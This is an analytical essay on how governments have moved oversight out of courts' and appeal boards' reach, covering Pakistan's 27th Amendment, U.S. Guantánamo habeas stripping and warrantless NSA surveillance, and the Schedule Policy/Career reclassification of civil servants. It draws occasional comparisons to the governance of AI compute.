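The government introduced the 27th Amendment in the Senate, the upper house, on 8 November 2025, the day the cabinet approved it. Zainab Malik reports in *Shifting the Scales* (2025) that many parliamentarians had not seen the full draft beforehand. The Senate passed a revised version on the evening of 10 November, with help from independents and opposition senators who broke with their parties. The National Assembly passed the bill with changes on 12 November, so it went back to the Senate, which gave final approval the next day, as Abu Bakar Khan recounts in *constitutional amendment reshapes judicial power and cements military authority*. President Asif Ali Zardari signed it that night.

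The Assembly passed the amendment by 234 votes to four, according to Such TV. It needed 224, and the coalition parties had gained more than ten seats when the constitutional bench reversed the earlier judgment in June. Without that reversal, the new court would probably not exist.

### What moved and what stayed

The *Constitution (Twenty-seventh Amendment) Act, 2025* (Gazette of Pakistan, 2025) replaces "Supreme Court" with "Federal Constitutional Court" in some articles and deletes others, including Article 184.

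| Matter | Before October 2024 | Since November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes between the federal and provincial governments | Supreme Court | FCC only |
| Direct petitions about fundamental rights of public importance | Supreme Court, with or without an application | FCC, if someone applies |
| Appeals from High Court rulings on the legality of official acts (Article 199) | Supreme Court | FCC, except in rent cases and most family cases |
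| Legal advice to the president | Supreme Court | FCC |
| Final decision on a government's move to dissolve a political party | Supreme Court | FCC |
| Serious criminal appeals and larger civil claims | Supreme Court | Supreme Court, unless an Act moves them |
| Appeals from the Federal Shariat Court, which tests laws against Islam | Supreme Court | Supreme Court |

Petitions and appeals already before the Supreme Court also moved to the FCC "forthwith", so the government did not have to wait for judges it distrusted to decide them. In Hungary, by comparison, an official could transfer cases one at a time.

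Under the new Article 189, the FCC's decisions on points of law bind every other court, including the Supreme Court, whose own decisions bind every court except the FCC. Under Article 175E(5), the FCC may also call for the record of any case pending in any court, on its own initiative, if it sees a substantial question about the meaning of the constitution, and may then make whatever order it thinks fit. The coalition gave the FCC this power a year after it removed a different power, in 2024, that had let the Supreme Court act on its own initiative.

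Under Article 175F, the FCC hears any appeal that an Act of Parliament assigns to it. An ordinary Act needs only a simple majority, so after November 2025 the coalition could move further subjects to the FCC without amending the constitution again. It did so on 5 March 2026, when Parliament changed the law on the National Accountability Bureau (NAB), the anti-corruption agency, to send appeals in its cases to the FCC. If a law on compute keyholders had a similar clause, a later government could reassign whole classes of workloads to a different approver with far less public debate than the original scheme received.

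The Supreme Court accepted the loss of the NAB cases. According to Abbasi (2026), in *SC rules FCC has exclusive jurisdiction over NAB cases*, three of its judges ruled in July 2026 that it could no longer hear even bail applications in them. The judges reasoned that statutes determine jurisdiction and that splitting a case between two courts would be unlawful. The affected cases included one against Imran Khan and his wife, who had asked the Supreme Court for bail.

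### The first judges

The coalition could expect a friendlier hearing because the prime minister had a role in choosing the first judges. The president appointed the first chief justice of the FCC from among the Supreme Court's judges, on the prime minister's advice. He appointed the other founding judges on the same advice, after consultation with the new chief justice. The amendment set no criteria for these choices beyond general qualifications. The clauses authorising them were written to disappear from the constitution once the judges were appointed, leaving only the ordinary procedure.

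The government chose Aminuddin Khan as chief justice of the FCC. He was close to the Supreme Court's retirement age of 65, but FCC judges may serve until 68. His record on the constitutional benches was already well known and included the ruling that had given the coalition its majority.

Shah and another Supreme Court judge, Athar Minallah, resigned on the day the amendment became law. Both had been in the reserved-seats majority. Ul Huda quotes their letters in *two Supreme Court justices resign in protest of 27th Constitutional Amendment*. Shah called a constitutional court above the Supreme Court "entirely alien to the common-law world", and Minallah wrote that what remained of the constitution was "a mere shadow". A Lahore High Court judge also resigned.

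Nobody had dismissed them, but the judges who care most about a court's powers may be the first to leave when it loses those powers, and a politically controlled commission can then fill the vacancies. The amendment also contained a more direct way of removing judges. A Supreme Court judge who declines an appointment to the FCC is treated as having retired, and so loses the post but keeps the pension. Pakistan's transfer of cases therefore came with several means of capturing both the old court and the new one.

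### The new court's first year

The amendment gave the FCC exclusive authority over disputes between governments and a long list of appeals, but it did not state that only the FCC may interpret the constitution. Criminal and civil cases can raise constitutional questions too. For instance, a defendant might argue that the trial was unfair.

In February 2026, Justice Aamer Farooq of the FCC held in a sales tax case that the power of interpretation had moved from the Supreme Court. Dunya News, in *FCC rules 27th amendment transfers interpretation power from SC*, reported that this covered ordinary laws as well as the constitution. Abbasi (2026), in *FCC summons Imran Khan's hospital transfer case record from SC*, reported that the Supreme Court lost the power only in matters within the FCC's constitutional jurisdiction. This narrower version fits the amended text better, because Article 189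 still makes the Supreme Court's rulings on points of law binding on lower courts, which would be pointless if it could not interpret any laws.

In a later judgment, also by Farooq, the FCC held that Supreme Court precedents have only "persuasive value" for it, as Hasnaat Malik (2026) reports in *FCC reasserts its status as apex court*. This follows directly from Article 189. The new judges are therefore free to keep or discard decades of rulings on fundamental rights.

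The two courts first clashed openly over Imran Khan's health. On 18 August 2026 the Supreme Court ordered the government to move him from prison to a private hospital. Three other prisoners asked the Islamabad High Court for similar treatment, lost, and appealed to the FCC. On 15 September the FCC used that appeal to call for the Supreme Court's records on Imran Khan. Attorney General Mansoor Awan supported the FCC, arguing that constitutional interpretation now belonged to it.

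The dispute raised a real legal question, since prisoners' medical care involves the right to life and two courts could have reached different answers. Law Minister Azam Nazeer Tarar insisted that the division of powers was clear, according to The Express Tribune's *Tarar says FCC, SC powers clearly defined* (2026). But at a hearing on 16 September, Supreme Court judges asked whether the FCC's order bound them, and then adjourned. By 11 October neither court had listed the matter again, according to Hasnaat Malik's *Imran case caught in jurisdictional deadlock* (2026). The August order formally remained in force, but the government had not fully carried it out. An official said that Imran Khan was in good health.

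A more serious dispute began on 12 October, when the federal government imposed an emergency and governor's rule on the province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, a PTI stronghold. The authorities deployed the army and detained hundreds of PTI workers and leaders under a public order law. The Peshawar High Court, which covers the province, began releasing detainees. On 5 November the FCC suspended every Article 199 case filed in that court since the emergency began. People usually challenge unlawful detentions under Article 199, but they also use it for many disputes with officials that have nothing to do with security.

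Lawyers objected, including a provincial bar council led by a pro-government group. On 16 November the FCC let the High Court resume work on all cases except those about the emergency, governor's rule and the detentions. Hasnaat Malik (2026), in *PTI fails to secure relief from constitutional court*, reports that the PTI's chairman asked the judges to let the High Court at least decide whether it could hear those petitions. They did not agree, and adjourned without setting a date. The provincial authorities had asked the FCC to keep the whole suspension in place because of continuing security threats, so they got less than they wanted. But the court held back the cases in which a judge might have ruled against the emergency or freed the government's opponents.

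These disputes are too few to show how often the FCC rules against the government. Newspapers concentrate on cases involving the PTI, but the court also handles tax appeals and other routine matters. In July 2026 it restricted its registrar's power to turn away constitutional petitions (Abbasi, 2026, *FCC curbs registrar's powers on petitions*), which should help people who want to sue the state. The PTI had also begun to lose in the Islamabad High Court before the FCC existed, after the government transferred three judges there. Still, Hasnaat Malik's review of the party's cases mentions no substantive victory in the new court, and the FCC intervened in both the hospital and the emergency disputes after another court had ruled for the PTI or its members.

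### Challenges to the amendment

Four judges of the Islamabad High Court were among the first to contest the amendment. They had an appeal pending before the Supreme Court and objected to its transfer to the FCC, a court created by the amendment they considered invalid. Court officials refused to accept their petition and told them to file it at the FCC. The Lahore High Court scheduled a hearing on several other petitions for 19 November 2025, but the amendment was still in force a year later.

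In August 2026 the Supreme Court's registrar refused a petition from Shabbar Raza Rizvi, a retired judge, on the same ground. It was at least the second such refusal, according to Express News' *سپریم کورٹ میں ستائیسویں آئینی ترمیم کے خلاف درخواست وصول کرنے سے انکار* (2026). Rizvi argued that an ordinary parliament may not change the constitution's basic features, much as India's Supreme Court had held in the 1970s. In 2015 Pakistan's Supreme Court had itself claimed a power to review amendments.

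The FCC's judges would have to decide whether their own appointments were valid. The new Article 239(5) also bars every court from questioning a constitutional amendment "on any ground whatsoever", regardless of any earlier judgment. Hungary's Constitutional Court could at least check whether parliament had followed the correct procedure. A Pakistani court that obeyed Article 239(5) could not, so it would have to reject a complaint about the six-day passage.

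### The case for a specialised court

The government had a respectable argument for hearing constitutional cases separately. The Supreme Court had 56,169 cases pending in October 2025. A constitutional dispute with political consequences can occupy many judges for weeks while people appealing murder convictions or land judgments wait. With a second court, one group of judges could concentrate on the constitution and the other on ordinary appeals. The FCC must also have equal numbers of judges from each province, which its supporters presented as protection for the smaller provinces.

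The idea dates back to at least 2006, when Nawaz Sharif and Benazir Bhutto, then exiled leaders of rival parties, signed the Charter of Democracy, which called for a federal constitutional court with equal provincial representation. Germany, Italy, Spain and many other countries have such courts. South Africa, whose law draws heavily on English practice, created a Constitutional Court in the 1990s, which weakens Shah's objection that the arrangement is alien to the common law.

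The backlog is a poor explanation for the form the reform took. Zainab Malik points out that critics put the number of cases pending in the lower courts at about 2.3 million, and a new court at the top would not reduce that number. Parliament could have reduced delays at the Supreme Court by adding judges there, without creating a higher court. The constitutional benches had already introduced specialisation in 2024, though the government might answer that they still took judges away from ordinary appeals. But neither reducing the backlog nor specialising required the prime minister to select the founding judges, or required judges who declined to join the new court to retire.

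The precedents also differ from the FCC in how their judges are appointed. The Charter of Democracy called for the constitutional court's judges to be appointed in the same way as other senior judges. In Germany, constitutional court judges need a two-thirds vote in parliament, which usually forces a government to seek opposition support. South Africa's president had a large say in the first appointments, but six of the eleven judges had to come from a judicial commission's list. The International Commission of Jurists objected to the FCC on similar grounds, because international standards call for an appointing body separate from the executive, clear procedures and objective criteria.

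The amendment also fits Versteeg's description of a dangerous change, because it reduced a court's ability to rule against the governing majority soon after rulings the majority disliked. The government could have eased much of this suspicion by leaving pending cases where they were and agreeing on the first appointments with the opposition. The ordinary appointment procedure would have been only a modest improvement, because judges now hold five of the Judicial Commission's thirteen seats.

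In November 2026 Bilawal Bhutto Zardari, the PPP's chairman and one of the amendment's chief supporters, complained that the coalition had passed it by "brute majority" rather than consensus. *Bilawal's speech raises more questions about FCC* (Hasnaat Malik, 2026) reports that he also asked whether the court could work if only the government trusted it. His party had voted for the amendment, and had earlier asked the Supreme Court to take the reserved seats away from the PTI. Undoing the transfer would take another two-thirds majority in both houses.

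## The United States, 2001–2008: detention and surveillance placed outside the courts' reach

In the United States, Congress can take some cases away from the Supreme Court with an ordinary law, whereas the governments of Hungary and Pakistan had to amend their constitutions. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush's administration at first tried to avoid court review without even an ordinary law. It held foreign prisoners at a naval base in Cuba, where its lawyers believed no American court could hear their cases. It also intercepted international communications without asking the court that normally approved such surveillance. Congress later passed laws supporting both policies.

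### The power to make exceptions

Article III of the Constitution lists the kinds of cases that federal courts may hear. A few, such as disputes between states, can start in the Supreme Court. Under the Exceptions Clause, the Court hears the rest on appeal, "with such Exceptions, and under such Regulations as the Congress shall make". Congress has never let the Court hear every appeal that Article III would permit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Exceptions Clause and Congressional Control over Supreme Court Jurisdiction* (2024). Judges have never settled how far Congress may restrict the Court's appeals.

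After the Civil War, Congress used the clause to stop the appeal of William McCardle, a Mississippi newspaper editor. The army, which then governed much of the defeated South, had detained him for publishing allegedly libellous and incendiary articles (summary of *Ex parte McCardle*). McCardle applied for a writ of habeas corpus, an order that makes a jailer justify a detention to a judge. A lower court turned him down, and he appealed to the Supreme Court under an 1867 law. *Jurisdiction Stripping* (Donahue, 2026) says the justices seemed likely to strike down the law that had put the South under military government. Congress repealed the right of appeal after the justices had heard argument (Heritage Foundation, *Appellate Jurisdiction Clause*).

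In 1869 the Court dismissed McCardle's case, explaining, "We are not at liberty to inquire into the motives of the legislature." But it pointed out that the repeal affected only appeals under the 1867 law. Later that year, in *Ex parte Yerger*, it agreed that it could hear a prisoner who had petitioned it directly under a 1789 law, which Congress had left in place.

Three years later, in *United States v. Klein*, the Court rejected a limit on its jurisdiction. The estate of a former Confederate sought the proceeds of property the government had seized during the war. The Court had already ruled that a presidential pardon entitled former Confederates to such proceeds. Congress responded by ordering the Court to dismiss any case that a claimant had won because of a pardon. The justices said that Congress could have "simply denied the right of appeal in a particular class of cases", but that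 it had instead used jurisdiction to dictate who should win and had deprived the President's pardons of their effect.

The two rulings are hard to reconcile on motive, which the justices declined to examine in 1869 but relied on heavily in 1872. A narrower reading is that the repeal in *McCardle* applied to everyone appealing under the 1867 law, regardless of the merits of their case, while the law in *Klein* removed jurisdiction only when one side had won. Scholars still disagree about what else limits Congress. Henry Hart argued in 1953 that exceptions must not "destroy the essential role of the Supreme Court in the constitutional plan". Herbert Wechsler saw no basis for exempting constitutional cases from the clause. Some scholars now want Congress to use the clause more often as a democratic check on the Court.

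### Why the government chose Guantánamo

The naval base at Guantánamo Bay covers 45 square miles of land and water in south-eastern Cuba. Under a lease signed in 1903, Cuba keeps "ultimate sovereignty" over the area while the United States exercises "complete jurisdiction and control". A 1934 treaty lets the lease run for as long as the United States doesn't abandon the base. The government could therefore exercise full control over the base while arguing that it was foreign territory.

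This was useful because of *Johnson v. Eisentrager* (1950), in which the Supreme Court refused habeas corpus to Germans whom American forces had captured in China, convicted of war crimes and imprisoned in occupied Germany. Government lawyers took the case to mean that foreigners held outside American territory could not go to American courts.

In December 2001, two Justice Department lawyers considered whether a federal court could hear a habeas petition from a prisoner at the Guantanamo Bay base (Philbin and Yoo, 2001, *Possible Habeas Jurisdiction over Aliens Held in Guantanamo Bay, Cuba*). They thought it could not, but saw some risk that a judge would disagree. A June 2008 New York Times article describes the department's advice more strongly, as an assurance that domestic law would never apply there. The military began holding prisoners at the base in early 2002, and held about 650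 by the time the Supreme Court considered their legal position.

Relatives of two Australian and twelve Kuwaiti prisoners at Guantánamo sued in 2002. They said the men had never fought the United States, and that the government had neither charged them nor let them see a lawyer. The lower courts dismissed the cases. The D.C. Circuit (2007), the federal appeals court in Washington, later explained that it had considered Guantánamo outside the jurisdiction of any U.S. court.

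### Two rulings and two statutes

The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three in *Rasul v. Bush* (2004). The law on habeas corpus lets federal judges hear petitions "within their respective jurisdictions". Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for five of the six, held that those jurisdictions included a base under exclusive American control. The government had conceded that an American citizen held at Guantánamo could go to court, and the law did not distinguish between citizens and foreigners. Justice Anthony Kennedy agreed with the result for different reasons. Dozens of prisoners then filed petitions.

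Because *Rasul* interpreted a statute, Congress could reverse it by changing the statute. It did so in the Detainee Treatment Act, which Bush signed on 30 December 2005. The Act provided that "no court, justice, or judge" could hear a habeas petition from a foreigner at Guantánamo, and barred lawsuits over prisoners' treatment and living conditions.

The Act replaced habeas with a limited review by the D.C. Circuit. The Defense Department had set up military panels, called Combatant Status Review Tribunals, to decide whether each prisoner was an "enemy combatant" whom the department could hold until the conflict ended. The D.C. Circuit could check whether a panel had followed the department's procedures and whether those procedures were lawful. The Act therefore exempted the detentions from habeas and transferred the remaining review to a single court.

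Congress passed the Detainee Treatment Act shortly after the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case of Salim Hamdan, a Yemeni prisoner challenging his trial by a military commission. As in *McCardle*, the government asked the justices to dismiss a case they had already taken up. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006) they refused by five votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts did not take part because he had ruled on the case as an appeals judge. The majority read the Act as not applying to pending habeas cases, so it avoided the constitutional question. It then held that the military commissions violated American military law and the Geneva Conventions. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in dissent that the Exceptions Clause "explicitly permits exactly what Congress has done here".

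Congress responded to *Hamdan* in less than four months, after taking eighteen to respond to *Rasul*. The Military Commissions Act of October 2006 authorised new commissions and removed habeas jurisdiction in "all cases, without exception", including pending ones. The removal applied to foreign enemy combatants "wherever held" (Congressional Research Service, 2009), so moving a prisoner away from Guantánamo would not restore the right to petition.

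### *Boumediene* and the test of control

The justices could no longer avoid the constitutional question by reading the law narrowly. On 12 June 2008, in *Boumediene v. Bush*, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Congress had acted unconstitutionally. Kennedy's majority opinion relied on the Suspension Clause, which allows the government to suspend habeas corpus only when public safety requires it during a rebellion or invasion. Congress had not claimed to be suspending habeas. The government argued that foreigners held in Cuba had no right to it, and that review by the D.C. Circuit was in any event an adequate substitute.

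Kennedy accepted that Cuba was formally sovereign at Guantánamo but refused to make formal sovereignty the test. If it were, the government could surrender sovereignty over a territory, lease it back with total control, and govern it without legal limits. That would let Congress and the President "switch the Constitution on or off at will". Habeas exists to check those who imprison people, and Kennedy wrote that they must not be able to manipulate the test for where habeas applies.

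The majority adopted a functional test, which depends more on practical circumstances than on legal labels. It considered at least three factors, and on each it distinguished Guantánamo from Landsberg, the German prison in *Eisentrager*.

| Factor | Landsberg, 1950 | Guantánamo, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| The prisoners' citizenship and status, and how fairly the government had established that status | Foreigners who did not dispute being enemy aliens; convicted at trials with lawyers and cross-examination | Foreigners who denied being enemy combatants; classified by military panels without lawyers |
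| The places of capture and detention | Both abroad; the United States answered to its allies for the prison and did not plan to stay | Both technically abroad; the United States had complete control with no end date |
| Practical obstacles to a court hearing | An occupied zone of 18 million people, with possible attacks by a defeated enemy | A secure base, and no credible argument that hearings would disrupt its work |

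"In every practical sense Guantanamo is not abroad," Kennedy concluded.

The substitute review also failed. The Congressional Research Service's *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008) lists the main defects the majority found. The Act did not let the D.C. Circuit order a prisoner's release, correct the tribunal's factual findings, or consider favourable evidence that emerged after the hearing. Prisoners might not know the most serious allegations against them, because they could see only unclassified records. Congress had sent their cases to a court with independent judges but withheld the powers those judges needed to free anyone the military had detained by mistake.

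Scalia, writing for all four dissenters, argued that habeas had never protected foreigners abroad. In passages that National Review reproduced, he accused the majority of playing "bait-and-switch" with a President who had relied on *Eisentrager*, and called the new test "manipulable". The criticism has some merit, since officials can't be sure how judges will weigh the test's three factors. But under a fixed line based on sovereignty, the government had known exactly where to put the prison. A rule on compute would involve a similar choice. If it covered only chips inside a country's borders, developers would know where to build to avoid it. A rule based on who controls the chips would be harder to escape but would cause more disputes.

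The functional test still left some prisons outside the courts' reach. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit applied it to Bagram, an American air base in Afghanistan, and denied habeas to three men who said the United States had brought them there from other countries. The judges gave great weight to the base's location in a war zone. Even at Guantánamo, a prisoner who won in court could remain in detention if no other country would take him and the United States would not admit him. For this reason, one critic quoted in *Boumediene v. Bush*, a set of teaching materials from Oxford University Press, called the whole process "a charade." The bypass had also worked for more than six years before the Court ended it.

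In March 2025 President Donald Trump's administration flew more than 200 migrants, most of them Venezuelans, to a maximum-security prison in El Salvador and paid the Salvadoran government to hold them. A federal judge in Washington ordered the planes to turn back, but the administration did not return the men. It admitted that it had sent one Salvadoran, Kilmar Abrego Garcia, by mistake, despite an immigration judge's order against removing him to El Salvador. Government lawyers argued that American courts could not order his return because he was in a foreign state's custody and only the President could negotiate with that state. In April the Supreme Court, with no recorded dissent, upheld an instruction to "facilitate" his release but told the lower court to respect the President's authority over foreign affairs. The administration brought him back in June to face criminal charges, and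 in July El Salvador sent the Venezuelans to Venezuela in a prisoner exchange. The government's argument was stronger than at Guantánamo in one respect, because the United States did not run the prison. But Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned that the same reasoning would let the government deport and imprison anyone, even a citizen, if it acted before a court could intervene.

### Wiretaps without the surveillance court

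The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) regulates electronic surveillance inside the United States for foreign intelligence. It normally requires the government to get an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose federal judges meet in secret and usually hear only from the government. FISA prohibits officials from conducting such surveillance unless a statute authorises it.

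In October 2001 Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some communications without going to this court. The fullest public account is the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the inspectors general (internal watchdogs) of five government bodies. The NSA could intercept a communication into or out of the United States if it had a reasonable basis to conclude that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or an affiliated group. The programme also included activities that were still classified when the report was published. Bush renewed it roughly every 45 days, based on threat assessments that intelligence staff called the "scary memos".

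Intelligence officials told the inspectors general that FISA applications took too much paperwork and too many senior approvals, and that the law had not kept up with changes in technology. Those were reasons to ask Congress for a faster procedure. Congress was receptive at the time and amended FISA through the Patriot Act in the same month.

John Yoo, one of the two lawyers who had written about habeas at Guantánamo, also supplied the early legal case for the wiretaps. In his first opinion directly on the programme, written in November 2001 after it had begun, he argued that Congress could not restrict the President's constitutional power to conduct national security searches. He therefore treated FISA as only a "safe harbor", a procedure the President could use or ignore. The remaining limit was the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches, and Yoo considered the wiretaps reasonable.

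Yoo did not mention a section of FISA that allows surveillance without a warrant for fifteen days after Congress declares war. That section suggests that Congress had considered wartime and wanted the court involved after those fifteen days. He also left out the leading Supreme Court case on presidential power, in which the Court rejected President Harry Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War. Nobody else in his office could correct him, because the White House had not told even his immediate superior about the programme.

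After Yoo left in 2003, his co-author on the Guantánamo memo, Patrick Philbin, reviewed the opinions with Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the office. They found serious errors and developed a different argument. A week after the September 2001 attacks, Congress had authorised the President to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible. Philbin and Goldsmith argued that this permitted wiretaps aimed at al-Qaeda, and that Congress itself had therefore made an exemption from FISA. Their argument left Congress more authority than Yoo's theory did, but the authorisation did not mention surveillance, and FISA's fifteen-day rule was still evidence against their reading. The two lawyers also concluded that their argument could not justify some of the classified activities.

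### A replacement signature

The attorney general had certified each renewal as lawful. No statute required the certification, but it reassured the NSA and the companies that cooperated. In March 2004, while Attorney General John Ashcroft was in intensive care, his deputy, James Comey, refused to certify the activities that Philbin and Goldsmith could not justify. Two senior White House officials, Alberto Gonzales and Andrew Card, went to Ashcroft's hospital room to get his signature. Ashcroft told them that Comey was the acting attorney general.

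Bush renewed the programme the next morning anyway, with a certification from Gonzales, the White House's own lawyer. Comey, Goldsmith and FBI director Robert Mueller prepared to resign. Within a week Bush decided to stop or change the disputed activities, although the wiretaps without court orders continued.

A cryptographic lock that required the attorney general's own key would have blocked this substitution, if the President could not change the list of accepted keys. The refusal in 2004 had an effect because senior officials were willing to resign, and their resignations would have been hard to explain to the public.

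### Disclosure and the return to court

The New York Times revealed the wiretaps in December 2005, and Bush confirmed them within days. In January 2007 the government began conducting them under orders from the surveillance court, and let the last presidential authorisation expire on 1 February. The arrangement seems to have lasted only until May, when the court withdrew its approval, according to the ACLU, a civil liberties group. In August Congress passed a temporary law that eased the restrictions on surveillance of people abroad.

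The FISA Amendments Act of July 2008 replaced it. The Act lets the government intercept, inside the United States, the communications of foreigners it reasonably believes to be abroad, as long as gathering foreign intelligence is a significant purpose. The surveillance court approves the general procedures but not each target. The inspectors general concluded that the Act gave the government "even broader authority" to intercept international communications than Bush's orders had given for the wiretaps he acknowledged in 2005. The Act also protected telephone companies from lawsuits over their earlier help. The surveillance court regained a role, but a weaker one than it had under the 1978 law, which the government did not follow in 2001.

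The surveillance court still has little authority over what the NSA collects abroad. Since 2008 the government has generally needed the court's approval to target an American overseas. But under Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan issued in 1981, the NSA can target foreigners and collect their communications outside the United States without asking the court. This collection can include Americans' messages, because companies often route or store them in other countries. The president can change the order without Congress's approval, and Bush amended it in the same month he signed the 2008 Act.

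### Who could object

The prisoners at Guantánamo could challenge the limits on the courts because their families knew roughly where they were and found lawyers. When Congress tried to end the habeas cases, the lawyers could ask judges whether it had succeeded, because courts normally decide whether they have jurisdiction. The government then had to defend its position in public.

People whose calls the NSA intercepted did not know about it, so they had no reason to sue. The surveillance court could not easily protect them either, because it rules on applications the government submits, and the government submitted none for these wiretaps. From January 2002 to January 2006, the presiding judge was the only member of the court who knew about the programme. Compute keyholders would be in a similar position to the court if they saw only the workloads developers chose to send them.

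After the programme was disclosed, a federal judge in Detroit found the wiretaps illegal in August 2006. An appeals court dismissed the case the following July because the plaintiffs, who were journalists, lawyers and academics, could not prove that the NSA had intercepted their own communications. Any evidence of interception was secret. The Supreme Court never decided whether the programme was lawful.

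Members of Congress knew more than the judges did. The NSA's records show 17 briefings for members and their staff before the newspaper reports and about 32 afterwards, but only a few people attended the early ones, and they could not discuss them publicly. Congress eventually required a full review in the 2008 Act (Aftergood, 2009, *Interim IG Report on Surveillance Program Released*). The inspectors general published their unclassified findings in July 2009, more than two years after the last authorisation had expired.

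## The United States, 2020–2026: civil service jobs reclassified out of an appeals board's reach

In June 2026 President Donald Trump ended the right of about 8,000 senior civil servants to appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which can overturn dismissals from the federal civil service. He did this by reclassifying their jobs so that they fell under a 1978 exception to the board's jurisdiction. He did not ask Congress to change the board's powers, whereas George W. Bush had needed an Act of Congress to keep prisoners' habeas petitions out of the courts.

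### The appeal and the exception

Congress created the board in the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978. It has three members and hears appeals from employees who have been dismissed, demoted, or suspended for more than two weeks. Most career employees gain the right to appeal after one or two years of service. Their agency must give them written notice and a chance to reply, and it may dismiss them only for "such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service". An administrative judge hears the appeal, and either side can ask the board's members to review the decision. The employee can then go to a federal appeals court.

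The right to appeal a dismissal to an outside body is much younger than the merit-based civil service. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which writes the government's personnel rules, emphasizes this in *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026). An 1883 law replaced political patronage with competitive examinations but left agencies free to dismiss people for most reasons. Veterans gained the right to an outside appeal in 1944, and most other employees gained it in the 1970s.

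The 1978 Act denies the appeal to people in jobs of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". *The Return of Schedule F* (Lawfare, 2025), by the law professor Nick Bednar, traces the history of this phrase. President Dwight Eisenhower created Schedule C in 1953 as a class of junior political appointees who work closely with senior officials and leave when the administration changes. A Senate committee explained in 1978 that the exception would cover the jobs then in Schedule C and some more senior ones. A House committee described the people in them as "generally political appointees". OPM accepts that administrations before Trump's applied the exception only to political appointments.

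Employees excluded by the Act usually cannot go to an ordinary court instead. In *United States v. Fausto* (1988), the Supreme Court held that Congress had meant the Act to be a complete system for reviewing dismissals, so employees it left out could not bring the same complaint elsewhere.

### From Schedule F to Schedule Policy/Career

Two weeks before the 2020 election, Trump signed an executive order creating Schedule F, a category for career employees in policy jobs who would normally stay on under a new president. Agencies were to propose positions for OPM to approve. One sign that a job belonged in the category was "viewing, circulating, or otherwise working with" proposed regulations, which thousands of employees do without shaping policy.

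Agencies interpreted the order very differently. The Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's executive office, tried to move 415 of its 610 employees, including administrative assistants and computer specialists. The Treasury said none of its jobs qualified. No agency had moved anyone by the time Trump left office, and President Joe Biden revoked the order in January 2021.

In April 2024 OPM issued a rule meant to stop Schedule F from returning. It defined the statutory phrase as referring only to political appointees. It also set procedures for moving jobs into such a category, and let employees appeal to the board if their agency ignored those procedures. Career employees moved against their will would keep their protection against dismissal. But OPM admitted that the rule "does not and cannot prevent a President from creating excepted service schedules".

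Trump revived the category, called Schedule Policy/Career in documents from later that year, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His order immediately suspended the 2024 definition and the procedures for moving jobs, which OPM had issued under powers delegated by the president. It did not suspend the guarantee that employees would keep their protection, which rested on a power Congress had given directly to OPM. OPM had to repeal that guarantee by writing a new rule. It published a proposal in April 2025, received about 40,500 comments, 94 per cent of them opposed, and issued the final rule on 6 February 2026, effective 9 March.

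The guarantee therefore lasted more than a year longer than the rest of the 2024 rule, but a new head of OPM could undo it by the same procedure that had created it. Only Congress could have protected the employees more firmly, and it had not passed a bill to do so, the Saving the Civil Service Act, when the final rule came out.

### The president's list

Under the revised system, agency heads propose jobs for the category, OPM makes recommendations and the president decides. The June 2026 order also requires agencies to explain in writing why any further job they propose belongs in the category.

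The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) notes that giving the president the final decision may put the choice of jobs beyond court review under the Administrative Procedure Act, although employees could still challenge the steps that agencies take to carry it out. Under the Act, courts can overturn an agency's decision if the agency has not justified it adequately, as a federal appeals court once did with an OPM reclassification, but they do not treat the president as an agency.

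OPM had estimated that about 50,000 employees would move. The president's first list, signed on 3 June 2026, covered about 8,000 employees in more than 4,800 positions, according to *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026). Anyone who held a listed position moved with it. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, told reporters that 97 per cent of the positions were at or above GS-15, the top grade of the main federal pay scale.

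Outsiders could not easily check these figures. The list identifies positions by internal codes, and Defense One (2026) reported that this left the number of employees and their grades unclear. In July members of Congress wrote to President Trump asking for the missing figures and complaining that the public could not tell how broad the change was.

Bednar analysed the listed job titles. The Office of Management and Budget had 137 listed positions in a workforce of 518, and the Department of Agriculture had 81 in a workforce of more than 74,000. Most of the common titles were managerial, and many of the jobs dealt with budgets, purchasing or personnel rather than public policy. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention listed epidemiologists and physicians.

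The list also includes career staff at independent boards and commissions, as the Partnership for Public Service's *Schedule Policy/Career extends beyond policy roles* points out. Members of these bodies depend on their staff for legal advice and investigations, so a president who can dismiss the staff has some influence over their work even if every member stays in office.

Bednar suspects that the administration began with senior managers because their reclassification is the easiest to defend in court, and that it will add less obvious jobs if it wins. That is a guess about motives, but nothing in the final rule would prevent the administration from adding those jobs. OPM did not define what counts as a policy-making job, and the president can extend the list with another order.

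### One dismissal under two sets of rules

Suppose Ellen Marsh, an invented GS-15 manager, runs a grants office at the Department of Commerce and has worked there for eighteen years. A political appointee tells her to approve a grant to a company. She replies in writing that the payment would be illegal, and the appointee decides to dismiss her for "poor judgment".

In 2019 the department would have had to give Marsh thirty days' notice, set out its reasons and consider her reply. If it had dismissed her anyway, she would have lost her salary but could have appealed to the board. The department would have had to prove its charges at a hearing and show that dismissal was a reasonable penalty. Marsh could have argued that it was punishing her for reporting a breach of the law. She could also have taken that complaint to the Office of Special Counsel, a separate agency that investigates retaliation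 against whistleblowers. If she had won her appeal, the board could have ordered the department to reinstate her with back pay.

Now suppose Marsh's job was on the June 2026 list. The appointee could dismiss her the same afternoon without proving anything, and the board would have to reject her appeal for lack of jurisdiction. Retaliation against whistleblowers would still be forbidden, but OPM (2026) has confirmed that employing agencies will enforce the ban instead of the Office of Special Counsel, so Marsh would have to complain to the department that had just dismissed her. She could still sue for racial or sex discrimination under other laws, and perhaps for a violation of her constitutional rights, but neither would help much if she was really dismissed over the grant.

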